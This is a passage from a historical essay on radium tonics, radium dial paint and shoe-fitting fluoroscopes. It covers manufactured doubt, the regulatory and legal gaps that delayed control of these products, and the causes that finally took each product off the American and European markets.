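
The shoe trade also disputed the evidence against its product, but less elaborately. C. R. Williams published his measurements of shoe-fitting fluoroscopes in 1949. Between then and 1957, representatives of shoe retailers denied in newspapers that the machines were harmful. They argued that the machines prevented harm, because badly fitting shoes damage the feet.

The denials were partly defensible, because nobody had reported an injured customer and the cancer risk from a few fittings was too small to observe. But the lack of known injuries did not show that the fluoroscopes were safe, and their claimed benefit was weak, since even salesmen called them a gimmick. The denials also left out the shop assistants, who received far more radiation than customers and had the least to gain.

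There seems to be no record of the trade paying for a rival study or stopping anyone from publishing. Williams and the others who measured the machines published freely, and the makers asked industrial hygienists for a national safety standard. The retailers issued ordinary self-interested denials, which newspaper readers could discount.

### Telling them apart

A researcher's funding is a poor test of honesty, because someone has to pay for most research on a product. Joseph Knef, a dentist on the painters' side who wrote the 1925 paper with Martland, was also open to suspicion. In 1926 he met U.S. Radium officials and offered them his services. He agreed that he could describe the same picture as a decayed jawbone or as ordinary gum disease, depending on who employed him. His evidence remained credible because other people could and did check it.

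To tell honest disagreement from manufactured doubt, it helps to ask who controlled publication, whether a person or company disclosed evidence against their own view, and whether they changed that view when the evidence changed. U.S. Radium fails on all three counts, but the individuals involved are harder to judge.

Flinn published under his own name, and there is no sign that the company edited his papers. He also changed his position in print while the company was still fighting claims. The most serious charge against him is that he did not disclose what he suspected in 1926. A scientist who suspects a hazard he cannot yet prove should write that the question is open, but Flinn wrote that there was no hazard. He also helped to settle cases out of court, and told a doctor that he could have done the same in New Jersey if others had not handled the matter badly. His 1926 paper was manufactured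 doubt. His 1927 and 1928 papers may show an honest change of mind, or they may show a man conceding what he could no longer deny. His statements to the press in 1928 make it difficult to believe that the change was honest.

**Field** argued with his critics openly, and nobody seems to have controlled what he published. He had a lucrative practice to protect and was careless with numbers, but the radium in his own body suggests that he believed in it. It is unclear whether he responded to evidence. He was still promoting radium in 1926, after Martland's paper, and his practice declined in the late 1920s as the dangers became known, perhaps because he changed his mind or because his patients did. He is best described as honestly wrong until 1925 and as someone who should have known better after that.

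William Bailey wrote his own advertising and kept selling radioactive products after the government ordered him to stop calling Radithor harmless. He too probably believed in radium. Argonne calculated that 159 µCi of radium-226 and 140 µCi of radium-228 had entered his blood, about as much as a person would absorb from 700 to 800 bottles of Radithor at the strength on the label. But his belief did not excuse calling Radithor harmless without evidence. He also had little need to manufacture doubt, because there was plenty already. *Substance of the sun*, a thesis on the history of radium medicines, describes how sellers exploited the public's confusion about radium while doctors slowly narrowed its use to cancer.

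### How much delay did doubt cause?

U.S. Radium kept Drinker's findings from the public for about 14 months, from June 1924 to August 1925. The effective delay was shorter, because Hoffman announced the cluster of cases in May 1925. Suppressing one report could not conceal the danger, because Martland, a county medical examiner, could measure it himself and published that year regardless of what the company wanted.

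Even so, a year was a long time for a woman who pointed her brush with her lips. By the estimates based on Flinn's own experiment, she could swallow between 2.5 and 17 µCi of radium a day. Over 300 working days:

Radium swallowed = 300 × 2.5 to 300 × 17 = 750 to 5,100 µCi

Radium entering the blood = one-fifth of that = 150 to 1,020 µCi

No bone cancer patient in the American studies had an intake below 100 µCi. A painter who started work just after Drinker reported could therefore have absorbed a dangerous amount before anyone published a warning.

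Most of the women at risk that year worked elsewhere. Lee wrote that U.S. Radium had a "mere handful" of painters left by 1923 or 1924, and that it had told them not to point brushes with their lips. In Ottawa, Illinois, the Radium Dial Company made about 4,300 dials a day in 1925, and told a government investigator that stopping the practice was nearly impossible. An earlier warning might not have changed much there. But in Waterbury, the company banned lip-pointing within months of Splettstocher's death and the publicity in New Jersey, which suggests news of the danger could change a factory's rules quickly.

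Flinn's December 1926 paper did little to prolong lip-pointing, because most factories had already given it up. It did more harm to women who were already ill. Some of them never learned what was wrong or whom to blame, and the time limit for suing ran out while they were still unsure. DeVille and Steiner think it is impossible to say how many painters Flinn talked out of legal action.

Doubt explains very little of why the products themselves stayed on sale so long. Radium paint was on the market for more than thirty years after Flinn conceded that Martland was right. The American Medical Association's approval of radium, which lasted until 1932, probably did more to sell the tonics than any company's expert did, and it was an honest mistake for most of that time. Retailers were still denying the danger of the fluoroscope in 1957, several years after the main American professional bodies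 had begun warning against it.

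## Gaps in the law

Experts can warn people about a product, but only its seller or someone with legal power can take it off sale. Regulatory lag is the time between knowing enough about a danger and controlling it effectively by law. It has three parts, because officials have to notice the danger, a legislature has to give somebody the power to act, and whoever holds that power has to use it. In the United States, federal officials noticed the dangers of radium quite early, but for decades they had little power to act.

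### Tonics: a law about labels

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 made it illegal to ship adulterated or misbranded medicines between states. A medicine was adulterated if it was weaker or less pure than its seller claimed. It was misbranded if its label was false or didn't disclose that the medicine contained one of a short list of drugs, such as alcohol, morphine and cocaine. Nobody had to show that a medicine was safe before selling it.

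Radithor passed these tests because it contained the radium that William Bailey promised, and radium was not on the list. Bailey could therefore legally sell water that could poison the buyer, though selling plain water as Radithor would have been illegal.

The Act was also weak against false promises of a cure. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act covered false statements about a medicine's ingredients but not about what the medicine could do. Congress extended it to false curative claims the next year, but only on the package or label, and only if the government could prove that the seller meant to deceive. Intent would have been hard to prove against Bailey, who seems to have drunk Radithor himself. The Act did not cover advertising that he sent out separately from the bottles. According to *Substance of the sun*, loopholes in the 1906 system let many radium companies trade freely.

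This left the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had created in 1914 to stop "unfair methods of competition". On 5 February 1930 it charged Bailey and his company with competing unfairly against other sellers of remedies. The complaint (Federal Trade Commission, 1933) also alleged that swallowed radium caused serious disease and that Radithor "might be seriously harmful to the patient". It alleged that Bailey bought concentrated radium solution from U.S. Radium, the dial painters' employer, and only added distilled water. He had written some of his medical booklets himself and published them under other people's names.

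Bailey at first contested the charges, then gave up in September 1931. The Commission issued its order on 19 December 1931, more than 22 months after the complaint. Under its 11 prohibitions, Bailey had to stop calling Radithor harmless, stop denying that its alpha rays were destructive, and stop claiming that it relieved any of the many illnesses listed in his advertising. The order also barred him from calling his firm Bailey Radium Laboratories, because he did not make Radithor in a laboratory.

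None of the order's 11 points stopped Bailey from selling the drink. He could also keep publishing doctors' praise for it, provided the doctors had used it on patients. The order carried no fine, so if he had ignored it, the Commission would have had to ask a federal court to enforce it.

The Commission challenged Bailey's advertising because it had no power over what he put in the bottle. In May 1931, while his case was still open, the Supreme Court narrowed the Commission's power over advertising too. In a case about an obesity remedy, the court ruled that the Commission had to show that false advertising hurt competing sellers, and that danger to customers was not enough. Bailey might have used this ruling in his defence if he had kept contesting the case.

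In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. If the maker had called it a solution, selling it would have been legal.

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following year. The Act required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. It also banned any drug that was dangerous when used as directed on its label, even if the label was truthful. A separate 1938 law let the Federal Trade Commission act against deceptive advertising without showing that it harmed competitors. Six years after the Radithor brand ended, the two laws closed the gaps that had protected it.

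### Workers: a time limit shorter than the disease

An injured worker in New Jersey could either claim workers' compensation, which didn't require proof that the employer was at fault, or file an ordinary lawsuit, which could bring much more money but usually required that proof.

The dial painters could not get workers' compensation. New Jersey's 1911 law covered accidents, and when the state added diseases in 1924, it listed only nine. According to DeVille and Steiner, publicity about the painters led the state to add "mesothorium or radium necrosis" in 1926, but the change did not apply to earlier cases. It also covered only bone decay, although Harrison Martland pointed out that radium would kill many workers who never developed it. The amendment could have helped almost nobody, because a worker had to claim within a year of her last exposure and most factories gave up lip-pointing around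 1926.

U.S. Radium then tried to block lawsuits too. It argued that the compensation law had replaced them, so a worker whose disease was not on the law's list of covered diseases had no remedy at all. No court ruled on this argument in a radium case, but New Jersey courts rejected it in cases about other diseases in 1931 and 1933.

The main obstacle to a lawsuit was the statute of limitations, which gave an injured person two years to sue. Time's *Poison Paintbrush* reported in 1928 that the two years ran from the start of the disease, but U.S. Radium's lawyers counted from the last day of employment. In the American radium records, no bone cancer appeared less than five years after a person first took in radium. By the lawyers' count, any painter who worked for less than three years would have lost her right to sue over bone cancer before the disease appeared.

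Few lawyers would take such cases for a share of the winnings. One lawyer settled three painters' claims in 1926 for $9,000, $3,000 and $1,000, then took no more such cases. The $9,000 went to the only one of the three still alive. On 18 May 1927, Raymond Berry, a recent Harvard Law School graduate, sued on behalf of five women: Grace Fryer, Katherine Schaub, Edna Hussman, Quinta McDonald and Albina Larice.

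New Jersey's highest court had held in 1920 that the time limit applied even if a defendant had fraudulently hidden the wrong. But the state had a separate Court of Chancery, which could stop a defendant from relying on the limit if the defendant's own conduct had caused the delay. Berry moved the case there in late 1927. The hearing began in January 1928 and resumed in April, when the defence said an important witness had to leave town. The next free court date was in September, and doctors thought the women had about a year to live.

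Newspapers were furious. A *New York World* cartoon of 20 May, which Kovarik and Neuzil reproduce, shows the doors of justice barred by "statute of limitations, summer vacation, postponement". U.S. Radium settled in June, four days before a trial. The company paid each woman $10,000 and $600 a year, plus medical and legal costs.

Berry thought he would probably have won in the end, but only after at least two more years of appeals. He also saw that the company had removed the five most sympathetic plaintiffs without a ruling on the time limit, and could wait for a weaker case.

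The company's lawyers fought later claimants hard. Time reported in 1929 that the five women were still alive and that another painter, Ethelwynne Metz, was claiming $200,000. The defence's detectives collected gossip about her private life, and one suggested secretly filming a painter to show a jury how easily she walked. In 1930 the company settled with Mae Canfield, another of Berry's clients, on condition that he take no more radium cases, which deprived the plaintiffs of their most experienced lawyer.

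DeVille and Steiner explain this conduct with an argument by the legal scholar Marc Galanter. A company that expects many similar suits can settle those it might lose and seek a judgment in those it expects to win, so the rulings that bind later courts tend to favour it. An injured person who sues once has no reason to turn down a good offer for the sake of future plaintiffs.

The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey ruled for U.S. Radium in *La Porte v. United States Radium Corporation* (1935). Irene La Porte had painted dials from May 1917 to December 1918 and for a few weeks in 1920. She stayed well until the autumn of 1927. Martland diagnosed radium poisoning in October 1930, and she died of bone cancer the following June. Her husband sued in May 1932, a decade after the two-year limit for filing suit had expired.

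La Porte's husband could avoid the limit only by showing that her employer had behaved dishonestly, for instance by concealing the danger. He failed because Judge Forman found that the company had no reason to know of the danger and so could not have concealed it. The company's ignorance had put La Porte at risk, but it also protected the company from her husband's claim. The judge wrote that using the factory's old methods in 1935 would be "not merely negligent but criminal". But he had to apply a law whose drafters had never imagined such a case, and he thought that legal change "must of necessity lag behind" scientific discovery.

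More than 800 women worked at the New Jersey plant between 1917 and 1923. DeVille and Steiner found that fewer than a dozen of them received any compensation, and know of no suit or settlement after the La Porte ruling over work at the plant.

In Illinois, a court ruling created the gap. Inez Vallat, a painter at the Radium Dial Company, sued the company for $50,000 under a 1911 law that required employers to protect workers from occupational disease. In 1935 the state's supreme court struck down the section she relied on as unconstitutional. Illinois passed a new law in 1936, and in 1938 its Industrial Commission ruled in favour of Catherine Donohue, another of the company's painters.

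Time limits have a purpose, because a company cannot easily defend what it did thirty years ago when witnesses have died and records have disappeared. Estep and Van Dyke (1964), in *Radiation Injuries*, called the existing limits "manifestly unfair" to people with late radiation injuries, but they also thought a blanket extension to thirty years would place an unrealistic burden on defendants.

Many courts later adopted a compromise called the discovery rule, which starts the time limit when the victim discovers the injury or reasonably should have. Even this might not have saved the La Porte claim. La Porte's husband sued 19 months after Martland's diagnosis, which was within the limit if it ran from that date. But she had feared radium poisoning since 1927, and the judge suggested that she could have found out sooner, although her doctor and dentist had told her she did not have it.

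### Machines: standards before bans

When the shoe-fitting fluoroscope appeared, no American law covered it or any other fluoroscope used outside medicine. According to The Henry Ford, 57 workers at a California shipyard suffered mutilating injuries between 1941 and 1943 from a fluoroscope in the company's first-aid station.

The American Standards Association set limits for shoe shops in 1946, but they were voluntary because the association was a private body. New York State adopted similar requirements in 1948, and other states and cities began to follow.

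Manufacturers asked the industrial hygienists for a national standard because they did not want to build a different machine for every city. The hygienists issued guidance in 1950, and according to ORAU, manufacturers could then advertise that their machines met it. Adrian had already used the 1946 standard this way, describing a new model as built "in full compliance with American Standards Association requirements".

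The hygienists set a limit on how much radiation a shoe-fitting machine should give, even though it was doubtful that shops should be using the machines at all. A parent who read that a machine complied with a national standard would probably have taken this as approval. Still, a machine that met the standard was safer than many that did not, and an honest manufacturer could reasonably want a clear limit.

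States and cities set stricter rules for shoe-fitting X-ray machines. Wisconsin 101 reports that Milwaukee, where the largest American maker was based, began regulating how and where the machines were used on 24 November 1950. The District of Columbia soon allowed only licensed physiotherapists to operate them, and Massachusetts later required a licensed physician. Few shoe shops employed either, so these rules came close to a ban. In 1957, nine years after the Detroit survey, Pennsylvania became the first state to ban the machines outright. States already had broad powers to protect public health, so most of that delay was the time they took to decide to use them.

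The FDA almost certainly did not ban shoe-fitting fluoroscopes in 1953, although some accounts claim it did. AuntMinnie's *FDA reviews history of 'shoe-fitting fluoroscope'* (2017) summarizes a video by the agency's historian, Vanessa Burrows, who explains that the FDA never acted against the machines because it had no authority over products that emit radiation until 1971. Pennsylvania also banned them in 1957, which would have been unnecessary if a national ban had already been in place.

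The number of state bans is less certain. Wisconsin 101 gives 34 by 1960, while AuntMinnie gives 33 by 1970. Both can be right only if a state repealed its ban. The difference may come from rules like the one in Massachusetts, which some writers could count as a ban and others as a restriction. More accounts give the 1970 figure, including Museum of Quackery's *Shoe Fitting X-Ray Device*, but they may all have taken it from the same source.

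A ban also needs someone to enforce it. In 1981 a department store in Madison, West Virginia, was still using a fluoroscope in its shoe department, although state law forbade it. When someone pointed this out, the managers gave the machine to the FDA.

The federal government gained power over such machines because of a problem with televisions. In May 1967 General Electric recalled 90,000 colour sets that gave off too much radiation, mostly in a downward beam. The Public Health Service believed the level could reach 600 times what experts considered safe. Tran (2006) explains in *The Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act of 1968* that the sets had broken only the industry's voluntary standard, so no law required a recall. Congress passed the Act on 18 October 1968. It allowed the federal government to set enforceable radiation limits for electronic products, and the FDA took over this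 work in 1971.

The television recall suggests that thinly spread harm doesn't always slow the law down. Nobody could identify a viewer the sets had injured, and the Surgeon General thought genetic damage very unlikely. Yet Congress acted within a year and a half. It had passed no law on shoe-fitting machines in the two decades since the Detroit survey. Americans had bought millions of colour televisions, and the recall gave them a specific event and a familiar company to worry about. By 1967 they had also lived through years of alarm about fallout from nuclear tests.

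Britain and Canada seem not to have tried to restrict the machines by law, as Duffin and Hayter found no legislation in either country. West Germany banned the last machines in 1973 and Switzerland did so in 1989, although ORAU suggests that only the United States tried to restrict them by law. The SPARK Museum dates the Swiss ban to 1959, but 1989 is more likely because the canton of Zurich alone still had 160 machines in use in 1960.

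### Radium outside atomic law

The longest American delay concerned radium itself. In 1946 Congress put the new nuclear industry under the federal Atomic Energy Commission, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later succeeded. According to *Radium Part II*, a history by the NRC's staff historian, the law covered uranium, thorium and the radioactive materials that reactors produce. It left radium to the states, which already had authority over it.

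Federal control of a radioactive isotope depended on its source, which made little scientific sense because two atoms of the same isotope are identical. Atoms from a reactor were covered, but those from the ground or a particle accelerator were not. State officials began asking Congress to close this gap in the late 1960s. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for power over the disposal of natural and accelerator-made radioactive waste, and Congress again did nothing, partly because it could not decide which agency should have that power.

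Fear of terrorism led Congress to close this gap. Experts in the 1990s worried that someone might steal old radium sources and put them in a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. This concern gained wide support after the attacks of September 2001, and in August 2005 Congress gave the Commission general authority over radium. That was 76 years after the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had suggested prohibiting radium dials. The new rules took effect on 30 November 2007, about thirty years after radium products had disappeared from shops.

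The gap was narrower than those dates suggest. NRC (2007) records that 34 states already regulated radium under the same standards as other radioactive materials. Most of the other 16 had some programme, though several did little more than keep a register of users. Federal agencies also had partial powers over transport, workplaces, drugs and pollution. The Breakthrough Institute's *Decay Fragments* argues that this piecemeal growth still affects American radiation law, because the legal limit on exposure can depend more on which agency is in charge than on the risk.

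### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave a more general reason why control comes late. When a technology is new, society can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people have built jobs, habits and investments around it, and control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. An early British royal commission on motoring thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

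This dilemma explains the delays only if officials were ignorant at the start and the product was hard to control by the time they learned the truth. The dial painters' case fits the first condition well, and Judge Forman's account of what experts knew in 1920 could illustrate it. But the case does not meet the second condition, because most factories soon gave up lip-pointing.

Radithor is a similar case. Its danger was unclear until 1925, but Bailey's firm was small and no other business depended on the drink. The government was slow because it had no power over Radithor, and the 1906 Act would have been just as weak when Bailey first sold it.

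The shoe-fitting fluoroscope fits the dilemma least well. Experts could have foreseen the danger to shop assistants' hands before the machine existed, and it never became hard to remove because shops could sell shoes without it.

Radium paint fits best. Pilots and soldiers came to rely on luminous instruments, so an abrupt ban would have caused real difficulties. The paint also left contamination that early control would have prevented. After gaining its new powers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checked places where manufacturers had once used radium in the states it directly regulated. NRC's *Radium* reports that five sites needed cleanup, all connected with former clock factories in Connecticut.

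One answer to the dilemma is to require sellers to produce the missing safety evidence before a product goes on sale. The 1938 Act does this for new drugs, but the 1968 radiation law lets manufacturers sell electronic products without prior approval, and officials respond if a problem appears.

Requiring approval before sale would probably have kept the fluoroscope out of shoe shops, or at least forced someone to measure its radiation before 1948. It might not have stopped Radithor, because an official who read Frederick Proescher's favourable reports on radium injections in 1920 could easily have approved the drink.

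## What took each product off the market

American law was slow to address all three products, yet all three disappeared. Products can leave the market for other reasons. A famous victim can frighten buyers away, customers can lose interest, insurers can refuse cover, lawsuits can ruin a seller, or another product can do the same job better. Safer working methods can also end a product's sale, although they can instead help keep it on the market.

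Several of these things usually happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say which one mattered, but comparing dates and places helps. A cause has to come before the decline, and if the product also declined in places where the cause was absent, it was not necessary.

### Tonics: a death after the sales had stopped

Radithor seems to have left the market before Eben Byers died at the end of March 1932. Recorded sales stop in 1930, and ORAU thinks Bailey's laboratory closed that year or early in 1931. Argonne National Laboratory writes that Radithor "met its end" after Byers died, but his death cannot explain why the sales stopped. It may have ensured that nobody revived the brand.

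Byers's illness may have hurt the product earlier. He gave up the drink in 1930, when his teeth began to fall out, and later developed jaw pain and severe headaches. Joseph Steiner, a Manhattan X-ray specialist, recognized the symptoms from several dial painters he had seen. In September 1931 the Federal Trade Commission sent a lawyer, Robert Winn, to interview Byers at his house on Long Island. Winn found him mentally alert but hardly able to speak, with most of his jaw gone. According to ORAU, Bailey did not contest the Commission's charges after Byers gave evidence.

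The press treated Byers's death as a scandal, and the American Medical Association published a full history of Bailey's businesses the same year. But Charles Moyar, who had prescribed the tonic, insisted that a combination of blood diseases had killed Byers. He also denied a report that 100 of his patients had radium poisoning, saying he had never had more than a dozen on radium water at once. According to Time, Bailey said in his defence that he had sold Radithor on doctors' prescriptions.

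The week Byers's death made the front pages, Jimmy Walker, the mayor of New York, was using a device that added radon to his drinking water three times a day. "I won't stop using it," he said. Radon water was much less dangerous than dissolved radium, but few newspaper readers would have known the difference, and the news probably failed to persuade some other customers too. Time also reported that few people were still drinking radioactive water on doctors' orders, which suggests the medical market had shrunk before Byers died.

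Bailey later said that the Depression, not the Federal Trade Commission, had forced him out of the patent medicine business. His claim has some support. Radithor cost $30 for a month's supply, more than many factory workers earned in a week, and sales ended in the year after the stock market crash. His three later radioactive businesses also failed quickly in the early 1930s. But Bailey was selling seaweed tablets in 1937, so the Depression had not driven him out of patent medicines. He also had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that cast no doubt on his products.

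The Commission's complaint came in February 1930, so the dates are as consistent with the complaint ending sales as with the Depression ending them. Annual or monthly sales figures might show which did, but only a total for 1925 to 1930 seems to survive.

The French brand Tho-Radia is a clearer case. Its face cream, which contained radium and thorium, went on sale in Paris in 1932, the year Byers died, and in the rest of France in 1933. Its makers recruited a doctor named Alfred Curie, unrelated to Marie and Pierre, and put his name on the packaging. A laboratory analysis in July 1932 found 0.223 micrograms of radium bromide in 100 grams of cream. Radium makes up a little under three-fifths of radium bromide by weight, so 100 grams of cream contained about 0.13 µCi of radium. A bottle of Radithor, which customers drank, held nearly eight times as much radium-226.

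In 1937 France restricted radioactive products to medical prescription and required warning labels with words such as "Poison". That April the company re-registered its brand without radium or Dr Curie. It went on selling cosmetics, added perfume and lipstick after the Second World War, and employed 80 to 90 people at its peak. The brand lasted until 1968.

The rule almost certainly led Tho-Radia's maker to remove the radium, because the company changed its product in the same year. It could do so cheaply because a face cream still works without radium. Bailey did not have that option, since Radithor without radium was just distilled water priced at a dollar. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that radium health products became unpopular once people learned of the harm, and that many countries then prohibited them. Tho-Radia does not fit that order well, because it was launched after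 the harm was known and was popular enough that its owners kept the name.

### Machines: when the attraction became a reason to stay away

The Wisconsin Historical Society argues in an essay that shoe-fitting fluoroscopes disappeared less because of regulation than because they had stopped attracting customers. By 1960, a machine was more likely to put off well-informed parents than to bring them in. Duffin and Hayter also found that the public's early enthusiasm and trust turned to suspicion and fear as attitudes to radiation changed. Lawrence links the machine's downfall to what researchers learned about radiation in the years after the atomic bombings of Japan.

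A change in customers' feelings would have reversed the competition that spread the machines. In the invented town, two shoe shops each make $5,000 a year without a machine. A machine costs $100 a year, and a shop that had one originally took $500 of profit from a rival that didn't. Suppose parents have become nervous, so a shop with a machine now loses $200 of profit to a rival without one.

Both shops keep their machines: each makes $4,900

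One shop scraps its machine: it makes $5,200, and the other makes $4,700

Both shops scrap their machines: each makes $5,000

Either shop now gains by scrapping its machine first, and the other then gains by following, without any official having to act. This would also explain why shop owners objected so little to losing a machine they had once thought indispensable.

ORAU also lists pressure from insurance companies as a cause. Insurers could have had good reason to worry. Customers had almost no chance of proving that a machine had given them cancer, but a shop assistant with damaged hands had a more obvious claim. An insurer can also raise its premiums without waiting for a court to decide what caused an injury. But the evidence for this pressure is thin. ORAU names no insurer and gives no date, premium or refused policy, so insurers could have led the change or joined it late.

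Sources disagree about when most states banned the machines, so it is unclear how much the bans contributed to their decline. Pennsylvania passed the first ban in 1957. The Wisconsin Historical Society reports that 34 states had bans by 1960. If so, most of these bans came just as the machines were disappearing and could have caused much of the decline. Other accounts say the total did not reach 33 until 1970, in which case many of the bans may have outlawed machines that shops had already thrown away.

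Duffin and Hayter found no legislation on the machines in Britain or Canada. The machines declined there too, though some were still running in 1970, so shops could abandon them without a ban. American shops did so about ten years sooner. American law may explain the difference, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Part of that gap exists because professional bodies in the United States warned against the machines about six years before those in Britain did. Measured from those warnings, the gap is at least four years rather than at least ten. British machines also gave about a tenth of the American dose, so British shops and officials had less reason to act quickly. State rules may still have removed the machines a few years sooner, but they explain less of the gap than they first appear to.

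The machines also lingered elsewhere in Europe. Visitors to Museion, the University of Copenhagen's medical museum, remember using them in the city's shoe shops in the 1950s and 1960s. The museum says that they went out of fashion as people became more aware of radiation, and that some countries banned them. West Germany's ban in 1973 and Switzerland's in 1989 came long after most shops had stopped using the machines. These late bans were still useful, because a shop with an old machine and unworried customers has no commercial reason to get rid of it, as was the case with the West Virginia shop in 1981.

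### Paint: a ban proposed and a better product found

In *Radium poisoning* (Martland and Stewart, 1929), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics proposed getting rid of radium dials. Its investigators visited 31 plants, including every important dial-painting establishment in the country. They found 42 people poisoned by radioactive materials, 23 of whom had died. Thirty-three of the 42 were dial painters, all of whom had used their lips to shape their brushes to a point.

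Ethelbert Stewart, the federal commissioner of labor statistics, concluded that the public did not need radium dials and suggested banning their manufacture and import. According to Argonne, he also set out guidelines for protecting workers, as an alternative for anyone who thought a ban too drastic. The Public Health Service later recommended protecting workers rather than banning the dials. The trade had also become small, and investigators found only about 250 workers directly exposed to radioactive material when they visited.

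The troubles of individual firms did not take the paint off the market either. U.S. Radium closed its Orange plant by 1926. Argonne attributes the closure to newspaper stories that made it hard to find new workers. According to Harvard's account, it followed an order from New Jersey's labour commissioner to carry out all of Drinker's safety recommendations. Both may have contributed. The company moved to New York City and continued on a smaller scale. In the 1920s it claimed that about 120 firms bought its luminous paint, so closing one workshop made little difference to the supply of dials.

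Something similar happened in Ottawa, Illinois, where dial painting with radium continued after the first company closed. Crawford (2025), in *the cold glow of tritium*, writes that lawsuits destroyed the Radium Dial Company in the 1930s, and that its president then founded a separate company, Luminous Processes, down the street. EPA's *NPL Site Narrative for Ottawa Radiation Areas* dates the first firm to 1918–36 and the second to 1937–78. The lawsuits probably mattered less than Crawford suggests, because Radium Dial won its main case in 1935 and Catherine Donohue won hers only in 1938, after the company had closed. Fear of further claims could still have been a good reason to start again under another name.

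The Second World War then revived dial painting. Among the dial workers whom Argonne identified but never measured, 35 started between 1935 and 1939, and 804 between 1940 and 1944. The government needed aircraft instruments, so it was unlikely to ban the paint used on them.

Watch and clock manufacturers began replacing radium with other radioactive materials in the 1950s. Strontium-90 and carbon-14 never sold widely (Boerner and Buchholz, 2007, *Radium Timepiece Dose Modeling*), but promethium-147 and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, did. Radium was gone from new American watches by about 1968 and from clocks by 1978.

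Tritium was safer than radium and also had practical advantages. Radium damages the paint it is mixed into, which halves the paint's brightness in about ten years. Tritium emits weak electrons that do less damage. Half of the tritium decays in 12.3 years, so a tritium dial also fades, but no sooner than a radium one.

Tritium paint needs much more radioactivity than radium paint to produce a useful glow because tritium's electrons are so weak. *Environmental Assessment of Consumer Products Containing Radioactive Material* (Buckley, Belanger and colleagues, 1980) gives averages of 1,850 µCi for a timepiece with tritium paint and 0.2 µCi for one with radium paint. These figures are a poor guide to danger because a watch glass stops tritium's electrons, while some of radium's gamma rays pass through the watch and its wearer.

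Companies that made radium dials could switch to tritium themselves. According to Crawford, U.S. Radium was making only tritium products by 1968, mostly for clocks and watches. A company that could sell its customers a better glowing dial had little reason to fight for the old one. Bailey and the makers of shoe-fitting fluoroscopes had no replacement to sell.

Government action seems to have mattered more in the end of Luminous Processes. UPI (1984) reported that officials warned the company several times about radiation in its plant, fined it $3,200 in 1977 and ordered it to close in 1978. If Crawford is right that it was the last manufacturer of commercial radium dials, that order ended the production of radium clocks in the United States.

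By then, though, most of the market had gone. Buckley and colleagues estimated that about 7 million timepieces with tritium paint, 2 million with promethium and 200,000 with radium were distributed in the United States in 1977. Radium's share was therefore:

200,000 ÷ 9,200,000 = 2.2%

The radium figure may be much too low. ORAU's *Radium Clock Face (ca. 1950s)* cites an estimate that one Florida firm sold as many as 2.5 million radium clocks between 1976 and 1978, or about 830,000 a year. Adding all of those to the 200,000 would raise radium's share to roughly 10%, so about nine in ten new luminous timepieces would still have used something else before the government closed the plant.

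Luminous Processes was itself using tritium. Around May 1980, the company wrote to federal regulators for permission to send five printing machines to its Canadian affiliate. Holm, who signed the letter, described the machines as the main equipment worth saving and said they had been used to apply tritium compounds to clock dials. The letter suggests that any future work at the plant would have used tritium, but it doesn't rule out radium work in the same building, because it covers only the machines the company wanted to keep.

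Some radium dial painting continued after 1978. Buckley and colleagues found no American manufacturer still making radium timepieces, but at least four firms were repainting old ones with radium, at a rate of about 5,600 dials a year. Amy Roeder's statement that radium paint was banned in the 1960s cannot be right for the United States as a whole, because radium clocks stayed on sale there for another decade and federal regulators had no general power over radium.

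Other light sources later replaced tritium in many uses. Strontium aluminate, which became common in the 1990s, glows for hours after exposure to light and is not radioactive, since it contains the stable form of strontium. However, it has to be charged. Crawford notes that some airliners use it to mark the escape path along the floor, and their crews must leave the cabin lights on for a time before take-off to charge it. Airlines accept this because it is easier than managing radioactive material. Cheap electric lights have replaced tritium in many other uses, including the lighting of digital watches.

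### How safer work kept the paint on sale

Ending lip-pointing probably helped radium paint stay on the market. The painters' deaths were the strongest argument against the dials, because the people who wore the watches came to almost no harm. Stopping the practice removed most of the danger without changing the product. Newspapers had no new painters with rotting jaws to write about, and there were few grounds for new lawsuits. Stewart suggested the ban at about the time it stopped being urgent.

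A safer way of making a product can cause more harm in total if it keeps the product on sale for longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old method injures 20 workers a year and that public anger would end the product in three years, after 60 injuries. A safer method injures one worker a year, and nobody objects. If the product then stays on sale for more than 60 years, the safer method will injure more workers than the old one would have.

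Old method: 20 × 3 = 60 injuries

Safer method for 50 years: 1 × 50 = 50 injuries

Safer method for 80 years: 1 × 80 = 80 injuries

The trade-off was much better than this for dial painters, because Argonne knew of no radium cancer in anyone who started the work after 1925. But dial painting also left Ottawa with 14 contaminated areas covering 25 to 35 acres, many of them in residential neighbourhoods. Clearing the Luminous Processes plant alone cost $2 million.

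The end of lip-pointing also made it easier to stop worrying too soon. Employees of Luminous Processes said in 1978 that they had been told this change had solved the old problem. They worked in unventilated rooms and washed their smocks at home. Pearl Schott, who worked there for 32 years, told UPI that managers often warned her to be careful with the paint because it was expensive, but "never to be careful because it was very dangerous".

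A method that reduces one risk can also increase another. Stewart noted that newer ways of applying the paint could replace hand painting, but each worker would then handle twice as much radium. She would swallow less of it but receive more gamma rays from the material on her desk.

Stewart's two proposals worked against each other. The better his guidelines protected the workers, the weaker his case for prohibition became, even though his other reason, that the public did not need the dials, was as good as before. Factories were still right not to leave lip-pointing alone in the hope of a ban, because painters would have gone on dying while officials argued, and the war might have prevented a ban anyway.

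### Ranking the causes

The table lists Radithor separately from radium drinks in general because Byers's death came too late to explain why Radithor left the market, though it may well have discouraged successors.

| Product or practice | Likely main cause of its end | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radithor | Federal complaint and falling demand, perhaps with help from the Depression | Weak: the causes overlap and yearly sales are missing |
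| Radium drinks in general, United States | Byers's death, on top of doctors' loss of confidence | Moderate: the scandal was large, but some users and doctors were unmoved |
| Radium in Tho-Radia, France | The 1937 restrictions | Strong: the company dropped radium the same year |
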